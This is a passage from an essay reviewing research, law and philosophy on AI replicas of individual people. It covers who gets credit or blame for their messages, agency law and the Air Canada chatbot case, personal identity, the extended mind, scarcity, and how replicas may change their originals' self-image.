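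Comparing the models with writing by hand tests the asymmetry more directly. Using the standard model reduced Robin's credit by 18.5 points in the United Kingdom, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. (A programming error made this comparison unusable in Singapore.) It didn't significantly reduce blame in any of the three countries, and British participants blamed Robin about 11 points more for using it. With the personalised model, Robin got 4 to 7 points less credit than for writing by hand, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So people who use a model personalised to their own writing may avoid most of the loss of credit that Porsdam Mann and colleagues predicted.

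The participants' comments suggest why. A participant from Singapore explained the credit by saying, "It's Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on". An American explained the blame by saying, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

The second comment points to the experiment's main limit, which is that it didn't cover replicas that publish on their own. Robin saw the post and chose to publish it, as Maya does when she approves a draft. If a replica published without approval, participants might blame its original less, because she never saw the words, or more, because she let it publish unchecked. How much credit they would give her is just as uncertain, since, unlike Robin, she wouldn't have decided that the post was worth publishing.

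The finding on credit has held up in one later test. Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*, showed 774 British participants identical paintings and varied the account of how the artist had made them. Participants again gave the artist more credit, and were more willing to call the artist the author, when told that the AI had learned from the artist's own work. They didn't like the paintings any better or find them more deserving of the name "true art". Several of the researchers also worked on the first experiment, so this extension of it is not an independent replication. The study didn't test blame, so that result still rests on Robin's blog post.

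Some people will give up their own money to penalise AI use, whereas rating someone in a survey costs them nothing. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026) used a "money burning" game, in which players can give up some of their own money to destroy someone else's. The more a person had relied on a language model for an earlier task, the more the others punished them. People who said they hadn't used one were punished more than people who actually hadn't, which suggests that the others didn't believe them. The task involved ordinary models, and people might react less harshly to the use of a personalised one. But once Maya's clients know that she has a replica, they may not give her credit for a message just because she says she wrote it herself.

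### Whether the AI absorbs some of the blame

An older experiment seems more encouraging for people whose replicas act for them. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had students chat with an anonymous partner and try to agree on which five of nine people should get places in a lifeboat. Some used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which suggested replies they could send with one tap. The partner was a member of the research team who followed a script and either cooperated or blocked any agreement.

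When the conversation failed on WhatsApp, students assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility. On Allo, they assigned 64% to their partner and about 16% to the AI. When the conversation succeeded, they gave the AI almost none of the credit. Students also trusted their partner more on Allo, whether or not they had reached agreement. A *moral crumple zone* usually means a human who takes the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash, but here the AI took some of the blame that would otherwise have fallen on a human.

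The partner never used the suggested replies, so people blamed the AI for a failure that a person had scripted entirely. Each of the failed conditions had only 24 students, but people blame AI in other settings too. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a scenario involving a person and an AI system. On average, they rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45.

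The originals in Liu and colleagues' interviews did not expect such protection, and planned to apologise and put things right themselves. When asked who was at fault, they typically blamed both the replica's developers, for designing a system that made the mistake, and themselves, for choosing to use it and supplying the data. One said "it is kind of on me" because they had consented to the replica. The originals did not blame the replica or the person talking to it.

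Liu and colleagues contrast this with Hohenstein and Jung's result, and suggest that people see a replica as an extension of themselves but suggested replies as an external tool. They may be right, but the two results concern judgments of different people. Liu and colleagues' originals judged themselves. Hohenstein and Jung's students blamed their partner less, and themselves slightly more, when they had AI suggestions than when they didn't. Both results fit a simpler pattern in which people excuse others, but not themselves, because of AI.

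The originals were also responding to an imagined mistake, and owning up to a real one is harder. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) predicts that people feel less answerable for a work when they had little influence over its content, especially if they see the AI as acting on its own intentions. Nobody has tested this yet. If it is true, a highly autonomous replica would weaken its original's sense of responsibility when other people most need her to put things right.

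Later work suggests that the crumple zone is less protective than it seemed. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to read a message from a friend called John that thanked them, apologised to them, bragged or blamed them. Half saw a label saying that AI had helped to write it. The label lowered John's warmth rating on a 7-point scale from 5.59 to 4.76 for thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. His rating was higher with the label for bragging (4.31, compared with 4.08) and blame (4.22, compared with 4.08), but neither difference was statistically significant.

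Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI help makes any message weaker evidence of the sender's character, so senders get less credit for kind messages and less blame for unkind ones. Their figures support the claim about credit much better than the claim about blame. John clearly lost credit for his good messages, but it is doubtful whether he escaped any criticism for his bad ones. This is close to what the asymmetry predicts. The originals who planned to apologise in person therefore chose well, because an apology their replica wrote would probably count for less.

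### The responsibility gap

These studies measure whom people blame, which may differ from who deserves blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could have predicted and controlled it. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could predict or control. If that behavior causes harm, there is a *responsibility gap*, meaning that no one can fairly be blamed.

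A replica seems to avoid this problem because it copies a particular person. Maya's replica draws its answers from her messages, imitates her judgement and replies under her name, so when it misquotes a price, she is the obvious person to hold responsible.

But this reply conflates the replica's resemblance to Maya with her control over it. If she had given the same powers to a generic assistant that knew nothing of her style, and tested it just as little, she would be equally responsible for the wrong price. Her responsibility comes from deciding to put the system in front of clients, and the resemblance adds little to it. Even her control closes the gap only for the kinds of mistake she could have expected, such as the wrong figures that language models are known to produce sometimes. For a stranger kind of failure, the gap may close only if she accepts responsibility beforehand, as a condition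 of using something she can't fully predict.

The reply fails altogether when someone else runs the replica. Suppose the former employer of an engineer called Daniel keeps a replica of him as a consultant, as Sensay's customers might. The replica tells a customer that a pump is safe at a certain pressure, and that pressure destroys the pump. The replica resembles Daniel as closely as ever, but he didn't test the system, can't correct it and doesn't know that the conversation took place, so the resemblance isn't enough to make him responsible for the broken pump. He would bear some responsibility if the false figure came from an old manual he had written, though the firm would still have chosen to keep using the figure without checking it.

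Daniel may still get the blame. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes the concern that the human operator nearest to an AI system, such as a doctor or a safety driver, becomes a "liability sink" for failures that others did more to cause. Blaming that person is unfair if the role was too demanding. Daniel is in a worse position than the doctor because he has no role at all and is connected to the system only by his name and manner.

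Bonagiri and colleagues point out that a company can use the resemblance as a defence. People blame Maya because the replica acted "as her", while the platform denies responsibility on the grounds that the model adapted to her data. Bonagiri and colleagues want high-risk replicas to keep logs that let a harmed person find out whether an action came from the replica, the person it copies, a user or an institution relying on it. Such a log would be Daniel's best proof that he had nothing to do with the pump.

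Jurors who can't assign fault to an AI may assign it to the user or the victim instead. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors stories in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself, and 36% of them assigned some to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Blame shifted from the AI to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

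In one of the four stories, someone fakes a kidnapping with a clone of a woman's voice. She and her husband are the victims, and according to the study's materials, her TikTok videos enabled the cloning. A person can thus end up partly at fault for the harm a replica does to her, even if her data went into it without her involvement. Under the rule of *contributory negligence*, a victim who is even 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers nothing. The more common approach, which reduces damages in proportion to fault, would give her $99,000.

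### How the law would treat a replica's promise

The law of agency determines when the acts of one person (the agent) bind another (the principal). The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has *actual authority* to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to do it. If Maya tells a human assistant that he may accept any deadline after the 10th, he has actual authority to accept the 14th.

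*Apparent authority* protects the other party. It exists when that party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and the belief comes from the principal's own conduct. Suppose Maya introduces the assistant to clients as the man who runs her calendar, then privately forbids him to accept any dates in May. If he accepts one from a client who doesn't know about the ban, the promise still binds her.

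A replica fits neither definition neatly, because only a person can be an agent and the law doesn't recognise a computer program as a person. The Restatement's commentary treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it. So does the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, although it calls such programs *electronic agents*. Under the Act, an electronic agent can form a contract for its user even if no human reviewed the terms. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from the user's decision to set up and use the program.

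On this approach, the replica's "Yes, the 14th works for me" probably binds Maya if a reasonable client would take it as a promise and the other requirements of a contract are met. Neither a private limit she had set in the product's settings nor the client's belief that he was writing to her in person would matter much. The law is stricter with her than Ludwig's account of proxies, on which nobody can speak for her to an audience that doesn't know about the arrangement. But a court could let her out of the deal if the client had talked the replica into a 95% discount that he must have known was a mistake.

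The Act's drafters mostly had in mind simpler programs that acted within preset instructions, and in their comments they left more autonomous ones to the courts. The Act also covers only business and government dealings between parties who have agreed to deal electronically. If Maya's replica promises a friend that she will come to his wedding, she faces only social consequences for breaking the promise.

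Clearer records of what an original has permitted would help in a dispute. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that platforms should have to let users operate their accounts through certified AI agents, whose authority must be explicit, limited in scope, revocable and open to audit. The proposal addresses the bargaining power of platforms, but a record of that authority would also show a court what Maya had allowed her replica to do. It wouldn't free her from a promise that went beyond those limits if the client had no way of knowing them.

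Daniel's case is different because apparent authority must come from the conduct of the person it binds. If his old employer sets up the replica and presents it to customers, its promises can bind the employer but not him. He would be at more risk if he knew that customers believed the replica spoke for him personally but didn't correct them. Under the Restatement, a person can be liable for staying silent while others rely on such a belief and are harmed as a result.

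### The Air Canada chatbot

No well-known case has tested these rules on a replica of an individual. The nearest precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral and asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

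According to the tribunal, Air Canada in effect argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

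The decision rejects the idea that an operator can shift blame onto its software, and that reasoning applies as easily to Maya as to an airline. Much of the rest of the decision doesn't apply to her as easily, and other courts don't have to follow it. The tribunal found *negligent misrepresentation* rather than enforcing the chatbot's answer as a promise. That finding means the airline had failed in its duty to its customer to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. A designer may owe such a duty to a client who pays for her advice, but she would rarely owe one to a stranger who chats with her replica online.

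Air Canada's chatbot was also wrong about a written policy, so anyone could check its answer. If Maya's replica tells a client that she thinks his plan is sound, whether that is right depends on what she thought. She could also warn people that her replica can't commit her to anything. A prominent warning would make it hard for a client to claim that he reasonably relied on a promise, but it might not excuse careless advice. Air Canada was held liable even though its chatbot linked to a page with the correct policy.

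Finally, Air Canada was the only party that could have been responsible, since its chatbot spoke for the company and imitated nobody. Under the tribunal's reasoning, the customer who dealt with Daniel's replica could recover the cost of the pump from his former employer. That reasoning wouldn't determine what Daniel could recover for the damage to his reputation, or whether he could make the firm switch the replica off, which depends on his rights in it.

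## Whether a replica is part of the person, and whether it makes them less unique

Questions about promises and blame arise because Maya and her replica are two different things. If the replica were Maya, its answer to the client would be hers, and nobody would have to ask whether she had authorised it. Hardly anyone believes that today's replicas are the people they represent, and Bonagiri and colleagues define a replica as a representation of a person, not the person. But some philosophers think a replica can extend a person, or carry on part of what matters about them, and others worry that copies make the original less valuable.

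### Being the same person

People use "the same" in two senses. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) give the example of two children who have the same bicycle and the same mother. The children have two bicycles that are exactly alike, or *qualitatively identical*. They share one mother, who, like everything else, is *numerically identical* only to herself.

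Two new billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, so a perfect imitation of Ruth would not be Ruth just because it was perfect. Nor does being the same person require likeness, since Ruth at fifty differs greatly from Ruth at five but is the same person. Theories of personal identity try to explain what connects the child and the adult.

According to *physical* theories, a person survives as long as their body or enough of their brain does. A replica contains no part of Maya's body or brain, so on these theories it can't be her, however well it imitates her.

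According to *psychological* theories, which *Against Coercion* (2026) counts among the leading views, a person survives as long as their memories, beliefs, intentions and character continue, provided the continuity has the right kind of cause. A replica does a little better by this standard, because its answers about last year's redesign, for example, depend on Maya's emails, which depend on what happened to her. But her emails record only a small part of her mental life, and the language model invents the rest.

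A bigger obstacle is that Maya is still alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a teleporter that scans a traveller and builds an exact copy on Mars, but leaves the traveller alive on Earth. The copy remembers the traveller's childhood, but the two can talk to each other and each goes on to have experiences the other lacks, so they are two individuals. Robert Nozick argues that in such cases the person is whichever later individual continues them most closely, as long as there is no tie. Today's Maya continues yesterday's Maya far more closely than any replica does.

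Having several replicas makes the problem worse. In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski expect multiple replicas to be common, because one all-purpose replica would hold too much sensitive information and different audiences need different things. Their examples are replicas that outlive the person, but the same reasons apply while the person is alive. Suppose Maya's employer runs a replica built from her project documents, and a design school where she teaches runs another built from her lectures. Somebody asks both whether a product is ready to launch, and the employer's replica says yes while the school's says no.

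The employer's replica and the school's replica can't both be Maya, because they would then be the same individual, yet one favours the launch and the other opposes it. If they copy her equally well, there is no reason to pick one over the other. This is Nozick's tie, and the natural conclusion is that neither replica is Maya.

*Distributed Human Identity* (2026) is more optimistic and proposes a "distributed but coherent replication of human identity" across several systems. One person can also have conflicting views about a launch, but that person is aware of the conflict and can settle it, whereas neither replica has access to what the other has said. Engineers could connect the replicas and add a rule for resolving disagreements, but this would make them one system speaking in two places, and it could still contradict Maya herself.

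*Narrative* theories instead try to explain what makes certain actions and experiences part of a person's life. Marya Schechtman argues in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) that people create their identities by understanding their lives as an unfolding story, which has to be coherent and fit the facts. Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues use a related notion in *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (2025). By *practical identity*, they mean the values, commitments and roles that give a person reasons to act. They note that a replica of someone's grandfather built from his talks with a grandchild would differ from one built from his talks with his drinking companions.

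A replica can recite Maya's life story, but the story isn't about the replica. Its actions can still become part of her story. If she finds out that it agreed to a deadline of the 14th and she works all weekend to meet it, that becomes an episode in her life, as a human assistant's mistake would. A conversation the replica has that she never hears about has no place in her own account of her life, though it may affect what happens to her. On this view, the replica can be part of Maya's life, as her job is, without being part of Maya herself.

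### What a replica might carry on

Parfit thought philosophers worried too much about identity. He argued that what matters in survival is *Relation R*, the links of memory, belief, desire and character between a person now and someone later. If these links are strong enough, it is rational to care about that later person as one cares about one's own future, even if the two are not strictly the same individual. Unlike identity, the links come in degrees and can hold between one person and several others.

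Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, use this idea to ask whether a replica could give people some of what they want from a longer life. They consider three reasons for wanting to live longer: to keep having experiences, to leave a mark on the world, and to support loved ones. They assume that current language models have no experiences, so a replica could not achieve the first, but they think it could partly achieve the other two.

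Iglesias and colleagues' main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her last book. She trains a model on all her writing, prepares a detailed outline of the ending and asks her spouse to run the model after she dies. It writes the rest in her style, and she would have approved of the result. The model has no intentions of its own, but they argue that hers were largely fulfilled, so in a sense she finished the novel through it.

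This works because some desires have *objective* conditions of satisfaction. An architect's wish that her cathedral be built can come true without her knowing. A wish to see Halley's Comet can't come true for someone in a coma when it passes, because she has to experience it.

The harder part of the argument is whether people should care about a replica for their own sake, beyond what it gets done. Iglesias and colleagues call the link between a person and a replica without experiences *Relation D*. It copies the pattern of Relation R from the outside, with nobody on the other end who feels or remembers anything. They compare it with two thought experiments by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, both about exact, conscious, biological copies:

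- A soldier must go on a mission that will certainly kill him. His superiors make a copy of him beforehand and let him choose which of the two will go. McMahan thinks most people would send the copy.
- A Pentagon employee learns that a nuclear missile will hit within a minute. There is just time to have a copy made in Alaska. McMahan thinks most people would prefer this to dying without one.

McMahan explains the soldier's choice by saying that people care most about the future of their own brain, as long as it can support consciousness. Iglesias and colleagues call this physical link *Relation B*. But the second case suggests that people also care somewhat about a copy. Iglesias and colleagues then replace the machine in the Pentagon with one that can make only a perfect digital replica, and they aren't sure whether the employee has any selfish reason to press the button. They tentatively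 rank the relations B, R, D, from strongest to weakest, but add that a strong Relation D might outweigh a weak form of the others. The novelist could reasonably spend her last lucid months training the replica instead of rushing the book.

The soldier's case is the relevant one for a living person, because the original and the copy exist at the same time. His choice suggests that people in that situation still care about the original rather than the copy, even though the copy is conscious and perfect. The missile case is persuasive because the original is about to disappear. Maya is in no such danger, so neither case gives her much reason to treat her replica's fate as her own.

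Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, make the stronger proposal that existence through time might itself be a matter of degree. They imagine a faulty teleporter that scrambles a few brain cells. One traveller arrives with a new favourite ice cream, while another, an astrophysicist, arrives believing that the Earth is flat. There is no single cell whose scrambling turns a traveller into somebody else. A replica might therefore be an extension of someone's personhood without being identical to them. But a diary or a loyal student also preserves some of a person's beliefs and habits. If any degree of connection counts, many things extend a person, and calling a replica an extension tells us little.

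#### Objections

The most common objection is that replicas are not conscious. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, accepts that replicas may help with certain aims, but holds that they will matter when they are conscious. This is a good reason not to care about a replica as one cares about oneself, but a weaker reason not to use one to finish a cathedral. Consciousness also would not make Maya's replica the same person as Maya. The soldier's copy is conscious, which makes it another person who can die on the mission. If Maya's replica ever became conscious, she would have to consider another person's interests when switching it off.

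Another objection is that the copy is too incomplete. Annoni and colleagues say a "digital twin" of a person could mean a system that produces similar outputs, represents the person's mind in a similar way, or has similar experiences. They argue that current systems do none of these well enough. Voinea and colleagues add that a replica can reflect only how people want to be seen or how others see them, because the data don't include thoughts they never expressed.

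Measurements of replicas' fidelity support this objection. Iglesias and colleagues' thought experiment assumes a perfect Relation D, but real replicas fall well short, and some resemble the bare language model more than they resemble the people they copy. A replica that mostly reproduces a commercial language model's habits does little to continue Maya.

Annoni and colleagues also say that Iglesias and colleagues appear to confuse the two senses of "same" when they ask whether a digital twin could extend the self, since a twin is by definition someone else. This criticism applies more to the word "twin" than to the argument. Following Parfit, Iglesias and colleagues ask what could matter to a person in the absence of identity, and take no position on whether a replica literally extends anyone.

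The objection most relevant to living people is about ownership of projects. *Who Achieves What?* (2025) argues that even the objective goods on Iglesias and colleagues' list have a subjective side. Wanting a novel to be finished is different from wanting to finish it. A runner who collapses a mile before the end of a marathon gains nothing if a friend runs the last mile for her, even if the friend copies her stride. Battisti (2025), in *The Authenticity Requirement*, similarly argues that using a replica to pursue these goods can defeat the purpose of pursuing them.

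How serious this is depends on the project. Suppose Maya is writing a manual for junior designers and lets her replica finish it. That works if she mainly wanted the juniors to have a manual, but not if she wanted to work out what she thinks about design, because the replica could only apply what she already thought. The dying novelist had no better option, whereas Maya could have finished the manual herself and perhaps changed her mind halfway through. But Maya can read what the replica wrote and reject it, while the novelist's spouse has to guess whether the novelist would have approved.

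### The extended-mind test

A thing can be part of a person without being identical to them, as a hand is. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can have parts outside the head. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. They claim that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, just as someone with a good memory would before recalling it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for others.

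Not every useful book is part of its reader's mind, so they list conditions that Otto's notebook meets:

1. It is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what it says automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some point in the past.

Clark and Chalmers are less certain about the fourth, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

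A replica could pass the test for being part of Maya if she asked it throughout the day what she had decided on earlier projects, it found her own notes, and she acted on them without questioning them. She would be using it as Otto uses his notebook, except that the replica is easier to search.

The case is different when the replica answers clients while Maya is elsewhere, because she doesn't consult it and can't automatically accept messages she never sees. If it infers that she would be happy with the 14th, she hasn't accepted that in the past either. Its answers also guide what the client does, whereas Otto's notebook guides what Otto does. Replying that the replica's messages are Maya's own actions would assume what the argument was supposed to prove.

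The replica would still fail the test if Maya read every message before it was sent. If she checks each draft and corrects some, she is treating them like a junior colleague's work, not accepting them automatically. Her careful review protects her from bad promises, but it also counts against the replica being part of her mind.

Running on a company's servers doesn't in itself stop the replica from being part of Maya, because Clark and Chalmers don't require a part of the mind to be in any particular place. They even allow that a secretary or a close partner might hold some of a person's beliefs. An occasional outage doesn't rule it out either, since people also lose access to their memories when they sleep. The company's control over the content is a more serious problem. If the company replaces the underlying model overnight, the replica may give a different account of Maya's views the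 next day, even though she hasn't learned anything or changed her mind. Otto couldn't rely on his notebook either if the shop that sold it rewrote it every few months. A replica that quoted Maya's own notes word for word, from a store that only she could edit, would largely avoid this problem.

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, draws on the extended mind thesis to argue that using AI to write to a romantic partner can support authenticity if the person uses it reflectively and shares in the writing. These conditions cover someone working on a draft with AI, but not a replica that writes to the partner without the person's involvement.

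### The scarcity argument

Even a replica that is no part of Maya might change what she is worth, by making her easier to replace. Danaher and Nyholm (2024), in *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*, examine an argument that goes as follows:

1. A person's scarcity adds to the value of their life, or of the choices and events in it.
2. Digital replicas make a person less scarce.
3. Therefore, digital replicas may make a person's life less valuable.

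Scarcity here means that Maya can be in only one place at a time, that she will live perhaps 80 or 90 years, and that there is only one of her. Danaher and Nyholm find much support for the first premise. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has said that if humans could scale as AI does, "We would lose a lot of our individuality." She and Andreas Theodorou argue that a person's death destroys a unique perspective, while destroying an AI tool does not. But scarcity can also seem like a misfortune, because someone who becomes a doctor will probably never be a musician as well, and it is hard to see how that improves her life.

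Danaher and Nyholm distinguish two kinds of scarcity. *Instrumental* scarcity is a person's inability to serve many purposes at once, or to serve them indefinitely. *Intrinsic* scarcity is the fact that each person is one of a kind, whatever use they are to others. Even a conjoined twin who saw nearly everything you saw could not replace you if you died. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that replicas reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent, which can be good or bad depending on the case, but that they don't reduce intrinsic scarcity and may even increase it.

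The distinction seriously weakens the argument, because no single meaning of "scarce" makes both premises convincing. The first premise is most plausible for intrinsic scarcity, since Maya's friends would mourn her because she was Maya, not because she could attend only one meeting at a time. The second premise is true only of instrumental scarcity.

Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, is harsher and concludes that the thesis has no support. In his reply, *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, Nyholm (2024) says the original question was how replicas "might be seen as affecting the value of particular people". This modest description matches the earlier article, which presented the threat as plausible at first and then rejected it for intrinsic scarcity. It makes clear that he and Danaher never held that replicas simply devalue people, but it doesn't show that the threat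 was plausible in the first place, which is what Lundgren denies.

The idea that a replica makes a person less unique probably gets some of its plausibility from confusing a person's value with the price of their time. In an invented example, Maya gives ten consultations a week at $200 each, earning $2,000. Her replica then gives 500 more at $10 each, and because clients now have an alternative, she can charge only $150 for her own. She earns less for each consultation she gives, but her weekly income has risen to $6,500 and she is useful to far more people. Neither her fee nor her income measures the value of her life.

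#### Relationships

In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) agree that a replica can't copy a person's consciousness, but find the idea of intrinsic scarcity unclear. Sometimes it seems to mean that a person is unique, and sometimes that they have a particular point of view on the world. The paper adds *relational scarcity*, the limit on how many meaningful relationships a person can keep up and how deep those can be.

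Replicas can ease the limit on how many relationships a person can have. An influencer's followers can all chat with her replica, and may get advice or entertainment from it. Replicas can't directly ease the limit on how deep those relationships are, because close friends have to live through the friendship together. Voinea and colleagues imagine sending a replica to talk to a friend, Eve, in their place. They would not experience the conversation and might not know what it was about, and Eve would be talking to an imitation. The replica could help only indirectly, by handling routine contacts so that the person has more time for Eve.

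That benefit depends on what people do with the time. Maya might spend a free evening with a friend, or she might take on another client. The contacts she calls routine may also disagree, like the friends in Liu and colleagues' study who would have been displeased to receive a replica's comments.

#### Uniqueness without scarcity

In *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, Sweeney argues that avatars can't make people less scarce, but that using them can still undermine the value of human uniqueness. This could happen if people stop caring whether they are dealing with a person or her avatar. If a woman's clients are as satisfied with her replica as with her, she is still as unique as before, but her uniqueness no longer matters much at work.

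Lange's *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity* extends the debate to groups. A board that is short of members could fill the empty seats with replicas and keep making decisions. This helps in the short run, but Lange expects that relying on replicas would weaken the trust and collaboration that make a group worth having.

The Columbia replicas' answers varied less than people's, so a board of five replicas running on one language model might agree far more often than the five people they represent. On present evidence, the resemblance between replicas of different people is a more immediate threat to uniqueness than having too many copies of one person, which is the subject of the scarcity argument.

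### When the real person has to be there

Danaher and Nyholm's principle for when replicas are permissible also requires that a replica not stand in for someone where others can rightly expect the real person. In their example, someone too busy to talk to their spouse after work sends a replica to chat with the spouse every evening. The spouse has somebody to talk to, but the point of the conversation was for their partner to listen. Sending a replica suggests that the partner doesn't care enough to listen.

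They admit that what a proxy expresses can change with custom. Paying strangers to weep at a parent's funeral would strike many people as disrespectful, but it was a mark of respect in ancient Rome and still is in Taiwan. Sending a replica might likewise become polite. Opinion could also turn against replicas, as it has against phones in classrooms, which many countries tolerated at first and have since banned or are considering banning.

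Custom can settle whether sending a replica is an insult, but it can't remove the spouse's other complaint, which is that the person who sent it doesn't hear what was said. If Maya's replica listens to her husband describe a bad day, Maya can't ask about it tomorrow or notice that it is the third bad one this week. A transcript would help only if she read it, and then she might as well have talked to him. The funeral example is a weaker precedent than it seems, because hired mourners usually join the family rather than replace it.

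This suggests a rough rule that the real person is needed when someone has a claim to that person's own attention, not just to information or a decision. Maya's husband has such a claim, and so does a friend she owes an apology, but the supplier with an unpaid invoice does not. An employee she is about to dismiss arguably has one too, since he should be able to put his case to the person deciding. Some cases remain open, such as the student who wants to talk to a real teacher when the teacher thinks a replica will do. The teacher has an interest in the answer, so her opinion shouldn't settle it.

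A person's claim to someone else's attention has limits. Voinea and colleagues describe a lonely grandparent in another country who talks to a grandchild's replica between video calls, while the replica sends the grandchild a summary. They think this may be better than some alternatives. It seems acceptable as long as the grandparent knows what they are talking to and the calls continue. If the calls become rarer because the replica works so well, the grandparent is in the same position as the neglected spouse.

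Such a change may be hard to judge once it has happened. *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges* (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) argues that if most bereaved people used replicas of the dead, grief would change, and so would people's standards for judging whether the change was good. Nobody can know those standards in advance. The same could happen to marriage or friendship. A couple who had sent replicas to each other for twenty years might sincerely report that they missed nothing, but they would have little experience of a marriage without replicas to compare theirs with.

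## How a replica can change the way people see themselves

A replica that changes a marriage may also change the two people in it. If Maya's replica writes tactfully in her name for a year, she may begin to write more tactfully herself, come to think of herself as tactful, or resent being taken for a tactful person. Researchers have asked people to imagine such effects, and older experiments with blogs and virtual reality produced some similar ones. There is still very little research on people who have lived with a replica that talks to others.

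### Three fears

For *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023), Patrick Lee, Dongwook Yoon and two colleagues gave 20 people of varied ages and backgrounds eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones. Participants considered how they would feel and how the clones might affect their relationships and the way they see themselves. The researchers describe the three main results in The Conversation.

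*Doppelgänger-phobia* is the fear of one's own double. Participants feared the clone itself and what somebody might do with it, and worried that it could exploit their identity or displace them. Yoon told Dazed that people react this way when they realise clones can turn human identity into a commodity. Caryn Marjorie had good reason for this fear, because a company kept running a replica of her after she had moved to its competitor.

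People can find replicas of themselves unsettling even when nobody misuses them. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (Shirvani, Crowley and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the singer Grimes talked to a replica of herself and called its mastery of her internal monologue "terrifying". *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people found avatars with their own faces more uncanny than avatars with strangers' faces. This discomfort might fade as people get used to their replicas, but worry about misuse remains reasonable for as long as somebody else controls the replica.

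*Identity fragmentation* combines the worry that a replica would make the participants less unique with the worry that it would disturb their sense of being one coherent person. The debate about scarcity dealt with uniqueness, but coherence is a separate matter. Maya could feel as unique as ever and still be unsure which of the opinions under her name last month were hers.

*Living memories* refers to what may happen when people talk to a replica of someone they already know. Participants worried that the replica would misrepresent that person or that they would become too attached to it. These conversations could also affect how the person who was copied sees herself. If Maya's husband grows fond of her replica's patience, she may start comparing herself with the replica.

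Lee and colleagues' participants only imagined these clones, so the study shows what people worry about, but not how often it would happen. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) summarises research which found that people overestimate how much future adversity will hurt them and underestimate how well they will adapt. The participants may therefore have been too afraid of their doubles. They may also have missed slower changes, such as a gradual shift in how they write, which are harder to imagine than a double taking their place.

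### Becoming more like the replica

Liu and colleagues interviewed social media users, who expected to start behaving more like their own replicas. The users had two reasons for expecting this.

Many participants thought they would use their replica to improve themselves, by reviewing its conversations and copying whatever had gone well. One participant admitted that this was "a bit of a challenge to your own personality". He said he would copy only traits he had already wanted to work on, which he saw as personal growth.

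The other reason was to appear consistent. Participants felt they would have to keep up the replica's manner in person if people had met it and come to expect that manner. One wanted to "keep the same level of interaction" but wondered whether she would be acting as herself or imitating her clone. She was imagining this pressure, since she had no replica of her own and had taken part by talking to a friend's chatbot.

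Copying a replica can close or open an identity gap, depending on why the person does it. Suppose Maya has long wished she were more tactful. When she borrows a gentle phrase from her replica, her behaviour (the enacted layer of her identity) moves closer to how she sees herself (the personal layer). Suppose instead that she sees herself as blunt and is proud of it, but a client who has dealt only with her replica expects her to be gentle. If she is gentle with him to seem consistent, her behaviour moves away from how she sees herself. Liu and colleagues expect this to cause negative emotions, because she has to choose between appearing consistent and being true to herself.

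The study's abstract overstates the finding when it states that users "tend to behave more like their clones". In the interviews, participants said only that they believed they would. The few short chats gave them very little to copy, and there was no time to observe whether anyone did.

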